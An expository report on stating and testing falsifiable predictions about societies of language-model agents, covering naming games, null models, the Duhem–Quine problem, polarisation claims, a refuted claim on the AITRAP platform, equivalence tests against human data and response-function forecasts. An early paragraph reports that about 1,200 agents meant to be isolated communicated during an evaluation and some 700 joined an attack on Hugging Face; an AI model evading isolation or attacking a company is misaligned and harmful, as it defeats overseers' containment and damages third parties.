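# Falsifiable predictions about groups of language-model agents: how to state them and how to test them

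## What makes a claim about an agent group refutable

A large language model is a program that takes in text, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and writes a continuation by drawing from those probabilities. A *language-model agent* is such a model run in a loop by another program. That program prompts the model, usually with a role, a memory of earlier events and a list of permitted actions, then carries out the action in the model's reply and prompts it again. An *agent society* is a group of agents whose outputs become part of one another's inputs. Researchers have reported that agent societies form norms, reach consensus, polarise and cooperate without being instructed to. For each of these claims about groups, we can ask what result would have shown it to be wrong.

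Refutable claims also matter outside research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, communicated during an evaluation in July 2026, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who runs that many agents needs claims about group behaviour that have been through tests that could have refuted them.

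### From a prompt to a group outcome

Suppose ten copies of one model play a game in pairs. In each meeting, two agents choose the letter F or J without conferring, and a match earns a point. Each agent's prompt contains these rules and the results of its last five meetings. A *parser*, a few lines of ordinary code, picks the letter out of each reply. In the first meeting, agent 3 replies J and agent 7 replies F. Neither scores, and the program adds the mismatch to both agents' memories. Agent 3's next prompt therefore contains a little evidence that partners choose F, which may shift its next reply. Suppose also that after a few hundred meetings, all ten agents reply J every time.

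This is a *naming game*, a standard set-up in which pairs try to agree on a name for something. The shared J is a *convention*, meaning that each agent does best to follow it because the others do, and F would have worked equally well. The prompts ask each pair to match, which explains agreement within a pair. But no prompt specifies that the whole group should end up using one letter, or which letter it should be.

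A *world* is one complete run of such a society, from its starting conditions to its end. The *network* is the pattern of whose outputs reach whom. Here any agent can meet any other. If the agents stood in a ring and met only their neighbours, a stretch of F and a stretch of J might survive side by side for a long time. Networks also allow *information cascades*. Suppose the agents answer a factual question one after another, and each agent's prompt contains a private hint and all earlier answers. If the first two answer J, the third may answer J against its own hint. Its answer then gives the fourth no new information, and an early mistake can spread to the end of the line.

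Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, write the loop down in general form. Agent $i$ has an internal state $h_i$. An exchange function $\phi_t$ turns the states of all $n$ agents into the information $d_i$ that each one receives, and the agent's own function $f_i$ turns that information, together with what it observes of its environment, $e_i$, into its next state:

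$$h_i^{(t+1)} = f_i\big(e_i^{(t+1)}, d_i^{(t+1)}\big), \qquad \big(d_1^{(t+1)},\dots,d_n^{(t+1)}\big) = \phi_t\big(h_1^{(t)},\dots,h_n^{(t)}\big)$$

In the letter game, $h_i$ is roughly the memory in the prompt and $\phi_t$ is the pairing of partners. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever the agents learn from one another is stored in their prompts and may be lost when someone clears them. The loop can still produce behavior that no single agent shows. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite experiments by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which populations of agents developed a collective bias although the individual agents had none.

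### Emergence as a matter of derivation

The most usable definition of "emergent" for this report comes from *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997). Suppose a system is made of small parts, and a rule (the microdynamic) fixes how the parts change. A large-scale state of the system is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step after step.

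His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. Those are the only rules, yet as far as anyone knows, running the game is the only way to find out whether the R pentomino, a connected figure of five living cells, will grow for ever. It settles down after 1,103 steps, inside a region of 51 by 109 cells.

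The definition carries over to agents if the random draws behind a language model's replies count as external conditions, as Bedau counts every accidental event in such a system. Someone who had the model, the prompts and the order of the meetings could then derive the final J by replaying the world, but only with a record of every random draw.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection, made by Wilson among others, that a definition built on underivability can only describe the state of our knowledge and not a real feature of the system. Bedau concedes that he has good empirical support, but no proof, for the claim that no shortcut can derive the R pentomino's fate. An experimenter can leave both questions open. In what follows, *emergent behaviour* means a pattern of the group that arises through interaction and that no instruction specifies. This definition is deliberately looser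 than Bedau's, because a pattern that arises through interaction may still be derivable with pencil and paper, and it would be odd to stop calling it emergent once someone had derived it.

### Demonstrations and predictions

In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Karl Popper (1957) compares Alfred Adler's psychology with Einstein's theory of gravitation. Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. In each case the explanation was feelings of inferiority, which made the first man need to prove that he dared commit a crime and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that the theory would not fit. Einstein's theory, however, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, which nobody would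 otherwise have expected. If Eddington's 1919 expedition had found no displacement, the theory would have been refuted.

Popper called a claim *falsifiable* if some conceivable observation would contradict it. He thought a theory was better the more observations it ruled out, and that a confirmation counted only if it came from a risky prediction. He also warned against predicting so vaguely, as soothsayers do, that the prediction can hardly fail.

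Like Adler's psychology, the claim "the agents formed a community" can be made to fit any outcome. If the agents agree, they have shared norms. If they quarrel, the community has factions. If they fall silent, somebody can describe a stable order. Such a claim usually accompanies a *demonstration*, a single run in which something interesting happened. A demonstration shows that the outcome is possible but doesn't rule out any result in the next run.

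One *prediction* for the letter game is that in at least 90 of 100 worlds, with this model, this prompt and ten agents, at least nine of the ten final replies will be the same letter. A result of only 89 such worlds would contradict it.

Judging whether that prediction is also risky requires a *null model*, a calculation or simulation of the results to expect if the claimed mechanism, here interaction, were absent. Suppose ten agents choose once each, with no partners and no memory. If each picks F or J with equal probability, nine or more will make the same choice in about 2% of worlds (22 cases out of 1,024). But if the language model picks J 90% of the time, nine or more will choose J in about 74% of worlds. A result of 90 worlds out of 100 would therefore be very unlikely under the first null model but a much more modest excess under the second, where a claim of "at least 70 out of 100"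 would probably succeed without any interaction.

A prediction can also seem risky when it has little chance of failing. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, object that many predictions in this literature are retrodictions, or matches to past events. A language model's training data may include those events, so the model can reproduce the outcome from memory, and removing names and dates from the prompt does not reliably prevent this.

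### What a failed prediction leaves open

No hypothesis yields a prediction by itself, which complicates Popper's picture. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem as saying that "the physicist can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test", only a whole group of hypotheses. Duhem adds that a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis in the group to change. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all claims to knowledge, hence the name *Duhem–Quine thesis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem holist underdetermination.

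Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the agents converge on one letter. Let $A_1, A_2, A_3$ be the *auxiliary assumptions* that the prompt explains the game correctly, that the model is the same throughout, and that the parser reads the replies correctly. If $H$ and all three assumptions imply result $O$, and $O$ does not occur, we can conclude only that at least one of the four is false.

When a prediction about language-model agents fails, there are often several possible explanations. Suppose half of the worlds end with F and J mixed. The agents may really not converge, or the phrase "without conferring" may have led some copies to randomise. The provider may have replaced the model between world 40 and world 41 without changing its name. Or the parser may take the first capital F or J it finds, and so read "For this round I choose J" as an F.

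Claims about agents can still be refuted. An introduction to Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* summarises Larry Laudan's reply, which is that the underdetermination thesis is either true but innocuous or dramatic and false. The innocuous version fairly describes the letter game. An experimenter can check the parser by reading a sample of replies by hand, log the model version, and run a second wording of the prompt, all without changing $H$. Once those checks pass, it is harder to justify blaming a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption.

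Popper objected to ad hoc repairs, in which someone adds an assumption after a prediction fails only to absorb the failure. Other repairs are legitimate because they lead to new tests. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, Adams and Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. "The parser misread the replies" is also a legitimate repair if someone then corrects the parser and runs new worlds. "These agents were not in a cooperative mood" is ad hoc because it only explains away the failure.

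### Can anyone predict emergent behaviour at all?

Some researchers think that looking for predictions misses the point of agent societies. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers mostly confine agents to fixed tasks, closed environments and narrow metrics, which suppresses what makes the groups interesting. Real societies renegotiate their values, and their institutions sometimes break down, so a simulation meant to resemble them should let agents and environment reshape each other without a fixed end. The paper calls unpredictability in such a system "a feature to be embraced" and argues that designers should treat it as an objective and evaluators should reward behaviour that nobody anticipated.

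Bedau's argument supports part of this view. If a pattern is weakly emergent, we can predict a particular history only by running the system, and he notes that some would refuse to call this prediction. If the system includes random events, we would also need to know those events in advance. Forecasting that agent 3 will reply J in its fortieth meeting is therefore hopeless for practical purposes.

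We can also predict how often something happens across many histories, even when we can't predict any single one. Bedau's example is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the Game of Life grid. In general, the only way to learn whether a given random starting grid will quickly produce a glider is to run it and watch. But over many random grids, the proportion that do so is stable enough to measure accurately, and Bedau writes it as a law: prob($X$ is $G$) $= k$, where $X$ is any random grid and $G$ is the property of quickly producing a glider.

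Sometimes we can calculate the frequency without running the experiment. Suppose we replace the language model in the letter game with the simplest imitator, so that at each step one randomly chosen agent copies the letter of another. This is the *voter model*, which Wu and colleagues cite as a case where mathematics gives both the final consensus and the speed of approach to it. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ agents hold J. The number of J-holders rises by one if an F-holder copies a J-holder, which has probability $\frac{n-k}{n}\cdot\frac{k}{n-1}$. It falls by one with probability $\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{n-k}{n-1}$. These probabilities are equal, so the expected share of J stays constant. Every world eventually ends with all J or all F, so the probability that it ends in J equals J's share at the start. If seven of the ten agents start with J, then J should win about 70% of worlds. The model doesn't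 predict which ones, but if J won 95 out of 100, that would be strong evidence against the imitation account.

A claim can also predict the direction of a change. Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which simulated creatures forage, reproduce and mutate, and in which the mutation rate is itself heritable. He and his collaborators conjectured that evolution works best when it balances keeping old strategies with trying new ones. Earlier runs had placed that balance at or just below a band of mutation rates between about 0.001 and 0.01, so selection should push the rates down into that band. The rates did fall into the band, but they wandered in control runs where the mutation-rate genes drifted at random, which served as a null model. In a sharper test, the experimenters scrambled every creature's foraging genes at step 333,333. If the conjecture was right, wiping out everything the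 population had learned should make novelty valuable again and raise the mutation rates. The rates rose, and later fell back. Bedau says this "regularly" happens but gives no count of runs, which is a weakness. Still, the conjecture clearly ruled out a fall or no change in the rates after the scrambling.

*Tipping points*, the values of a starting condition or parameter at which a group's final state switches, are harder to predict. Wu and colleagues mention Granovetter's threshold models as a case where simple individual rules give unpredictable collective results. In a ten-agent version, each agent adopts J once a certain number of others have done so, and the agents' thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first agent adopts unprompted, which triggers the second, and so on until all ten have adopted. If the second agent's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the process stops after one adoption,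 even though the average threshold has only moved from 4.5 to 4.6. The full list of thresholds is enough to predict both outcomes exactly, but a prediction based on the average alone, or on a list with one slight error, may be completely wrong.

Whether language-model groups resemble the tractable cases or the delicate ones is an empirical question, though there are hints. Wu and colleagues find that language-model agents tend to act as an "average persona", varying less than people do, and that groups of similar agents tend towards calculable equilibria. They consider this a defect because they want to learn about human societies, but it should make the agents themselves easier to forecast. Ferrarotti and colleagues answer that even identically trained agents can reach different collective outcomes, depending on initial conditions, context and who interacts with whom. The two positions are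 compatible. In the voter model, for example, identical agents reach different outcomes in different runs, but the proportion of runs that will reach each outcome is known in advance. Researchers have since forecast some outcomes of real language-model groups from measurements on single agents.

This leaves the case for embracing unpredictability weaker than its advocates suppose. Their proposal to reward unanticipated behaviour requires a record of what somebody anticipated, since otherwise anything can be called a surprise afterwards. Their case is stronger for fully open-ended societies. If agents can invent kinds of action that no one has listed, no one can predict how often those actions will occur, and if the society never settles, a proportion measured in the first thousand steps may not hold in the next thousand. A prediction about such a group has to specify the period it covers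 and the behaviours it counts. If an unlisted behaviour appears, the experimenters can add it to the list and start a new set of worlds.

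## Writing a claim that can fail

The period that a prediction covers and the behaviours that it counts are only two of the things its author has to fix. *EvoBelief* (2026), which describes an agent that learns about its environment by testing hypotheses, has a compact template for the rest:

$$H := (C \land A \Rightarrow Y)$$

Each hypothesis states that if condition $C$ holds and the agent takes action $A$, the agent should observe consequence $Y$. The agent stores each hypothesis with a procedure for testing it, the evidence so far and the scope that the evidence supports. For example, the agent may find that a sample decomposes when heated above about 80 °C. It limits this claim to the compound it tested, and extends it to other compounds only after it has evidence from them.

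In a claim about an agent society, $C$ covers the *population* (which agents) and the *setting* (what they do and who hears whom), and $A$ is letting them interact. $Y$ must specify a *measured quantity*, a *comparison*, a *threshold* and a *deadline*. The author also has to list the *scope conditions*, the limits within which the claim should hold, and state which results would refute the claim and which would leave it undecided.

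### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim that language-model agents polarise when they discuss politics could refer to any model with any prompt. To make the claim testable, its author first defines the population as 20 copies of one dated model version, each prompted to read some other opinions and then update its own. The prompt gives no advice about how to treat disagreement. This matters because Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, placed agents in two opposed communities and found that they converged under a default prompt but stayed apart when the prompt gave them a confirmation bias.

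The author borrows Yang's setting of two communities. Opinions are on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means full support for new nuclear power stations. The ten agents in one community start near 20, and the ten in the other start near 80. Each agent mostly reads opinions from its own community and occasionally one from the other.

What to measure depends on what "polarise" means. Two communities may move further apart, or each may become more uniform while the distance between them stays the same. The author chooses distance and computes a *gap ratio*, which is the difference between the communities' average opinions at the end divided by the difference at the start. A ratio above 1 means the communities have moved apart.

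Opinions may also drift when agents hear from nobody else, for instance if each new query moves their answers closer to the model's default. The author therefore adds control worlds in which the agents revise their opinions just as often but see only their own. This comparison isn't enough by itself, because interaction could raise the gap ratio from 0.3 in the control worlds to 0.5 in the others while the camps still moved closer together. So the author requires the average ratio to be at least 1.10 and at least 0.10 higher than in the control worlds.

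The deadline has two parts. The agents get ten rounds, since otherwise a defender could always reply that polarisation takes longer. The experimenter gets until 30 November, since otherwise the claim could stay open for ever. The scope is this model version, prompt, network and topic. An author who wants to make a claim about politics in general would have to draw several topics at random and test them all. The finished claim reads:

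> Twenty agents (model version M, prompt P) start in two communities, one with opinions on nuclear power near 20 and the other near 80. Over 50 worlds, the mean gap ratio after ten rounds will be at least 1.10, and at least 0.10 higher than in 50 worlds where agents see only their own opinions. The claim is refuted if either 95% interval lies wholly below its threshold, and supported if both lie wholly above theirs. Any other result leaves it undecided. If the worlds are incomplete on 30 November, the author withdraws the claim.

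It would probably fail. Yang's default agents ended with gap ratios between 0.38 and 0.55 across five models.

### What different claims rule out

No finite experiment can refute an *existence claim*, such as "some group of agents will form a convention". After 500 worlds without a convention, the next might still produce one. The claim becomes refutable once its author sets a limit, such as at least one convention in 200 worlds.

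One clear counterexample refutes an *absence claim*, but no number of worlds can prove it. Yang gave strongly opinionated agents a hostile neighbour and found that none of the five models moved away from the neighbour's opinion. Yang infers from this that default groups do not polarise spontaneously on such tasks. The strength of an absence claim depends on the number of trials. If something happens in 3% of worlds, a sample of 100 worlds will contain no cases of it about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$), so finding no cases in 100 worlds is still compatible with a rate of nearly 3%.

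A *directional claim* states that one quantity will be higher than another, which rules out the reverse order and a tie. Claims that order several groups can be riskier. Yang predicted from measurements on single agents that two of five models would form more convergent groups than the other three, and they did. There are ten possible pairs, so a random guess would have had a 10% chance of being right.

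Yang derives a *tipping-point claim* for the two communities, using a simplified calculation in which each round multiplies the gap between them by

$$g = 1 + 2\gamma\beta\,\frac{a_{\text{out}}}{d}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength with which agents respond to others' opinions, and $a_{\text{out}}/d$ is the share of an agent's links that lead to the other community. The coefficient $\beta$ is negative if the agent moves towards that community and positive if it moves away. The tipping point is $\beta = 0$, because the gap shrinks below it and grows above it. No model that Yang measured had a positive $\beta$. Only a mathematical stand-in for the agents crossed the tipping point, so the claim about what happens beyond it is untested on real agents.

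A claim about mathematical form can rule out a whole family of theories at once, whatever values their parameters take. Many classical models of opinion are additive: each neighbour contributes separately to a total, which moves the agent. Yang proves that in any such model, an agent that responds to one neighbour must respond at least as strongly to a group of neighbours who agree with one another. The two responses therefore cannot be negatively correlated across models. In free-text discussions among 15 language models, the correlation was −0.48, which counts against additivity. But a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and Yang calls the result only suggestive.

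Finally, an *equivalence claim* states that two quantities differ by less than a fixed margin. It rules out large differences in either direction.

### Why a number risks more than a direction

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) pointed out that better measurement has opposite effects on tests of theories in the two fields. Physical theories typically predict values, so a more precise instrument narrows the range of results that agree with the theory and makes the test harder to pass. Psychological theories often predict only that one group will score higher than another, and more precision makes that kind of test easier to pass.

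Two groups almost never have exactly the same average. Meehl and David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs of variables. If some difference nearly always exists and the data are precise enough to detect it, a directional prediction from a worthless theory has about a one-in-two chance of success.

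Suppose that giving agents names instead of letters changes their true rate of cooperation from 50% to 51%. With 100 worlds per condition, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference about 7% of the time. With 100,000 worlds per condition, it detects the difference more than 99% of the time. Someone who chose the predicted direction by tossing a coin would then "confirm" a theory in about half of such experiments. Simulated worlds take little enough compute for this to be a practical concern. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card.

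A numerical prediction is less likely to succeed by luck when its range is narrower. If every rate from 0 to 1 were equally likely, a prediction of 0.40 give or take 0.05 would succeed by luck 10% of the time, and one of 0.40 give or take 0.01 only 2% of the time. In practice, some rates are more likely than others. Five of Bin Tareaf's twelve models had a cooperation rate of 1.00 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A prediction of 1.00 give or take 0.01 for that game would be precise but not very risky.

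With enough data, a prediction of exactly 0.40 will fail even if the true rate is 0.403. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, respond to Meehl with a "good-enough principle", under which the researcher decides beforehand how close a result must come to the prediction. This range is an *acceptance band*. Without some such commitment, theories tend not to be refuted. Meehl (1990) describes how theories in the softer parts of psychology attract enthusiasm, then produce ambiguous results and receive ad hoc amendments, until researchers lose interest in them.

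### A registered claim on AITRAP

AITRAP is a public platform where language-model agents explore six problem domains by writing *nodes*. Each node extends an earlier node, called its parent. A *bridge* is a node whose parent belongs to another domain. Agents can also register claims about the platform and put a stake on them, and other agents can challenge them. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) follows one claim from its registration on 19 October 2026 to its refutation six days later.

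The claimant predicted that, as the network grew, most bridges would continue to have parents in a single *lineage*, the set of nodes that descend from one root. Five of the nine bridges that existed by 20 October did. Nobody could have tested the claim as originally worded, because it did not define a bridge or a lineage or specify which data would decide the matter.

Three challenges from other agents led to three revisions. Version 2 counted a bridge as inside the lineage if its chain of parents led back to the root. Version 3 set the claim to be judged at the first snapshot of the platform with at least 20 bridges, and required the author to declare the claim refuted if no such snapshot appeared by 25 November. Version 4 combined the clauses on 21 October, with a threshold of 50%. As a calibration check, it also required any program that judged the claim to first reproduce the known labels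 of the nine original bridges, five inside the lineage and four outside.

The check soon caught an error. The first program compared the first eight characters of the root's identifier with full 36-character identifiers, so it never found a match and reported that 0 of 79 bridges belonged to the lineage. This result appeared to refute the claim, but the program had also missed the five original bridges that did belong, which revealed the fault before anyone issued a verdict. The corrected program found 9 of 79, or 11.4%, in the snapshot of 25 October. The author refuted the claim and gave up the stake. Two days later the count was 11 of 82.

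This is a real prediction with a real refutation, but it has several weaknesses:

- **Definitions.** Version 4 existed 3.4 days before the deciding snapshot, and a content hash confirms that nobody changed it afterwards. But the claimant had already seen the first nine bridges when the definitions took shape. Lei and Lei accordingly describe the terms as locked after challenge, and not as preregistered in the strong sense of fixed before any data.
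- **No rule for uncertainty.** Suppose the lineage's true share had stayed at 55.6%, and each bridge was an independent draw. A snapshot of exactly 20 bridges would still have fallen below 50%, and so refuted the claim, about 23% of the time.
- **The snapshot.** The rule called for the first moment with at least 20 bridges, yet the snapshot held 79. Unless dozens of bridges appeared at once, the count had passed 20 earlier. The platform's record is permanent and timestamped, so someone could reconstruct the share at the twentieth bridge, but Lei and Lei report it only at 79 and 82.
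- **Dependent observations.** Only nine agents created the 79 bridges, and three of them created 65. If we treat the bridges as independent, the 95% interval for the lineage's share runs from 6.1% to 20.3%. When Lei and Lei resampled whole creators instead, it ran from 1.4% to 51.6%.

In response to the last point, Lei and Lei say that the verdict compares a complete count with 50% and involves no sampling. That is correct for this snapshot, but the original claim was about a pattern that would persist as the network grew, and the wider interval is more informative for that claim.

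The claim also did not state the conditions under which it should hold. On 21 October, two hours before version 4, the platform changed its rewards. Over the five days before the verdict, the number of bridges grew from 9 to 79, but the number in the lineage grew only from 5 to 9. Lei and Lei suggest that the new rewards diversified the origins of bridges, but they say they formed this hypothesis afterwards and do not use it to defend the claim. They recommend that future claims name the versions of the rules under which they should hold.

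They also argue that a self-refutation deserves more weight than a self-reported success because it runs against the author's interest. The argument has some merit, since Lei Zhenbing, who founded AITRAP and is the human behind the claimant agent, did lose a stake. But the refutation also gave him the subject of a paper, and it is one event on one platform, reported by people who took part in it.

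Other predictions on AITRAP show what happens when parts are missing. In *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, a companion audit of the platform's 22 agent seats, Lei and Lei (2026) evaluated a prediction that the number of recorded events per node would fall below 7.0. When they chose that threshold, the ratio was already within 0.4 of it. The ratio fell from 7.36 on 16 October to 7.07 on 25 October and about 7.01 a day later. Because the prediction had no deadline, it had neither succeeded nor failed. Another prediction was that the Gini coefficient of activity, which is 0 when all agents are equally active and approaches 1 when a single agent does everything, would exceed 0.7. It was about 0.58 for agents' activity scores but 0.745 for their node counts, and both 95% intervals included 0.7.

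### Testing whether agents behave like people

Many claims about agent societies are equivalence claims, because researchers want to use agents as stand-ins for human participants. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for testing equivalence. If researchers find no significant difference between agents and people, the two may be alike, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

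The null hypothesis of an *equivalence test* is that the agents' average differs from the human one by at least a margin $\varepsilon$. The researcher fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance, computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference below $-\varepsilon$ and one against a difference above $\varepsilon$. A small experiment produces a wide interval, so it usually fails to show equivalence.

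Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark applies such tests to twelve open-weight models in games with published human results. He deposited the margins publicly on 15 August 2026, about three hours before the first run. In the public-goods game, four agents each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds and decide how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every agent, so contributing a point earns the group 1.6 points but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. People typically start by contributing about half and then give less and less. SILICA's reference values for human contributions are 0.50 of the 20 points in round 1 and 0.15 in round 10, with a margin of 0.10.

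| Group | Round 1 | Round 10 | Equivalent in round 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference value | 0.50 | 0.15 | |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.97 | yes |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.48 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.00 | no |

For Llama3.1-8B, the standard deviation across 30 runs was 0.10, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.08 for the difference from people, inside the 0.10 margin. Qwen2.5-7B differed from people by exactly 0.10, with no measurable variation. It passed only because the test allowed a difference equal to the margin.

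Eight of the eleven models with complete data matched people in round 1, but none did in round 10. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell only in Qwen3-32B, one of the three that missed the human starting level. A match in round 1 is weak evidence, because a program that always contributed half of its points would match too. By contrast, a simple program that contributes more when others do started at 0.48 and declined to 0.07, much as people do.

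The agents also responded to punishment differently from people. In one version of the game, an agent can spend 1 point to take 3 points from another. This option raised contributions in the human experiment that SILICA uses for comparison, but it lowered the agents' final contributions in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. A test of only the opening round would not have shown these declines.

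The benchmark's most positive result comes from a weaker test. In a naming game with 24 agents and ten possible names, ten of the twelve models formed a convention in most of their runs. Bin Tareaf tested whether this went in the same direction as the human result, in which a convention always forms, but not whether the two were equivalent. He could also estimate, for seven models, how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established convention. None of these estimates fell within the human range of 21% to 25%, but in a group of 24, only a minority of exactly six agents falls within that range. Two models tipped at 20%, just below the range, and the other five needed 30% or more.

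These results apply to fairly small models. The human reference values come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that does not match them may still resemble other people.

### Stated agreement and what agents still represent

A claim that agents "reach consensus" could refer to their stated answers or to something inside the model, and what an experiment measures determines which claim it tests. SILICA's games, for example, record what agents choose.

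In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) separated the two with two-step questions. For example, an agent is asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, and it answers Madrid. Three scripted peers then say Rome, and the agent answers again. If it switches to Rome, the transcript shows agreement. But its first answer depended on a premise, Spain, that appears nowhere in the transcript. If the model's internal activity still represents Spain as it begins to answer "Rome", the model has computed the premise of an answer it no longer gives.

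Ni and Zou looked for the premise with the *Jacobian lens*, a method that converts activity in a model's intermediate layers into a ranking of the words the model is disposed to produce. Their score is the rate at which the premise appears among the top 100 word pieces, minus the rate for an unrelated place, so a score of 0 means the premise appears no more often than the unrelated place. They registered the layers and hypotheses before running the test questions. In a later test, they also hid the agent's earlier answer from it.

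| Model | Gave in | Premise score if it gave in | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Premise score if it gave in, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Almost all Llama agents changed their stated answers to match their peers', but few Qwen3.5-4B agents did. The Qwen3.5-4B result depends heavily on whether the prompt shows the agent its earlier answer. When it could no longer see that answer, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions. A claim about conformity therefore needs to specify how much of their own history the agents can see. According to the premise scores, agents in all four models could state agreement while still representing the premise of their original answer, although this effect was negligible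 for Llama when its earlier answer was visible.

The cut-off at 100 word pieces is also part of the claim. With a cut-off of 10, the score falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.00 for the other three models. With a cut-off of 500, the four scores are 0.70, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.21. Ni and Zou had planned to use 10, but it selected no layers on their development data, so they changed it to 100 before the test runs.

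Neither a high nor a low score shows whether an agent still believes its original answer. In a control condition, a coordinator told the agents what to state regardless of what they believed. They complied almost every time, yet the score was only 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models. An agent that has been told what to say may not compute its own answer. The authors had already abandoned an earlier measure, which was meant to read the agent's preferred multiple-choice letter directly. When a coordinator dictated the letter, that measure ranked the agent's own choice first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so it could not detect a known disagreement.

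Not all of the registered predictions worked out. One compared two ways of attacking an answer, but it couldn't be tested because no Qwen3.5-4B agent gave in to one of them. Another was that having answered before would strengthen the premise, which was true only for Gemma. A third was that, in Gemma agents that gave in, the Jacobian lens would be no better at reading the premise than an older method, the logit lens, but the Jacobian lens scored 0.24 and the logit lens 0.05.

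Ni and Zou compared agents' stated answers with the answers they represented internally, which might reveal dissent that stated agreement hides. They used open debates among three copies of each model. After the first round of discussion, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate as the most common internal one in all four models, for example 76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B.

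## Predicting a group from measurements of one agent

An experimenter can derive a numerical prediction before the group runs by using a loop to give one language-model agent the same fixed prompt 200 times, with no memory of the earlier runs. Such predictions are harder to make about people, because a person would remember the earlier occasions.

The experimenter repeatedly sends a single agent the prompt that agents will receive in the group, varying only the information about other agents, and records how often the agent acts in a given way. The resulting table of probabilities is the agent's *response function*. The experimenter then uses this function in a model of the network to calculate what the group should do, and runs the real group to check.

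The calculation is usually a *mean-field theory*, which replaces each agent's particular neighbours with their statistical average. For example, if 30% of agents have shared a post, a simple mean-field theory treats each of an agent's contacts as having shared it with probability 0.3, independently of the others.

### Cascades among 1,000 agents

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) applied this procedure to information cascades on a simulated social network. All the agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open-weight model. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, quoted a post, and stated that $m$ of the $k$ peers the agent follows supported the post. It then asked for a YES or NO on whether to reshare it. The prompt included nothing about the agent's earlier decisions.

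A random fraction of the agents, the *seeds*, shared the post at the start. Every other agent was asked whether to share it each time the number of sharers among its contacts went up. An agent that declined could still share when asked again, but an agent that shared could not undo it. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". Each network had 1,000 agents. Agents averaged two contacts in one kind of random network and five in another. The third kind, a *Barabási–Albert network*, grows by linking each new agent to three existing ones, which leaves most agents with three to five contacts and a few hubs with very many. For each post and network, Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions between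 2% and 26% (nine fractions for the gun post on the Barabási–Albert network).

They measured the response function separately, as

$$f(m,k) = P(\text{agent shares} \mid m \text{ of its } k \text{ contacts have shared})$$

with 200 queries for every combination of post, $m$ and $k$. They covered 147 values of $k$ between 1 and 155, and the standard error of each probability is at most 0.035.

The agents' probability of sharing a post depended on both the number and the fraction of their contacts who had shared it, whereas most models of contagion assume that people react to only one of these. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared with a probability of at most 0.01. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had done so,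 and an agent with 152 contacts at about 10%. The post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, an agent shared the gun post with probability 0.82 and the other three posts with probabilities of 0.23 or less.

The calculation needs one more step, because an agent may face the question several times. An agent that ends up with $m$ sharing contacts has had $m$ chances to share, so the probability that it has done so is

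$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m}\big(1 - f(m',k)\big)$$

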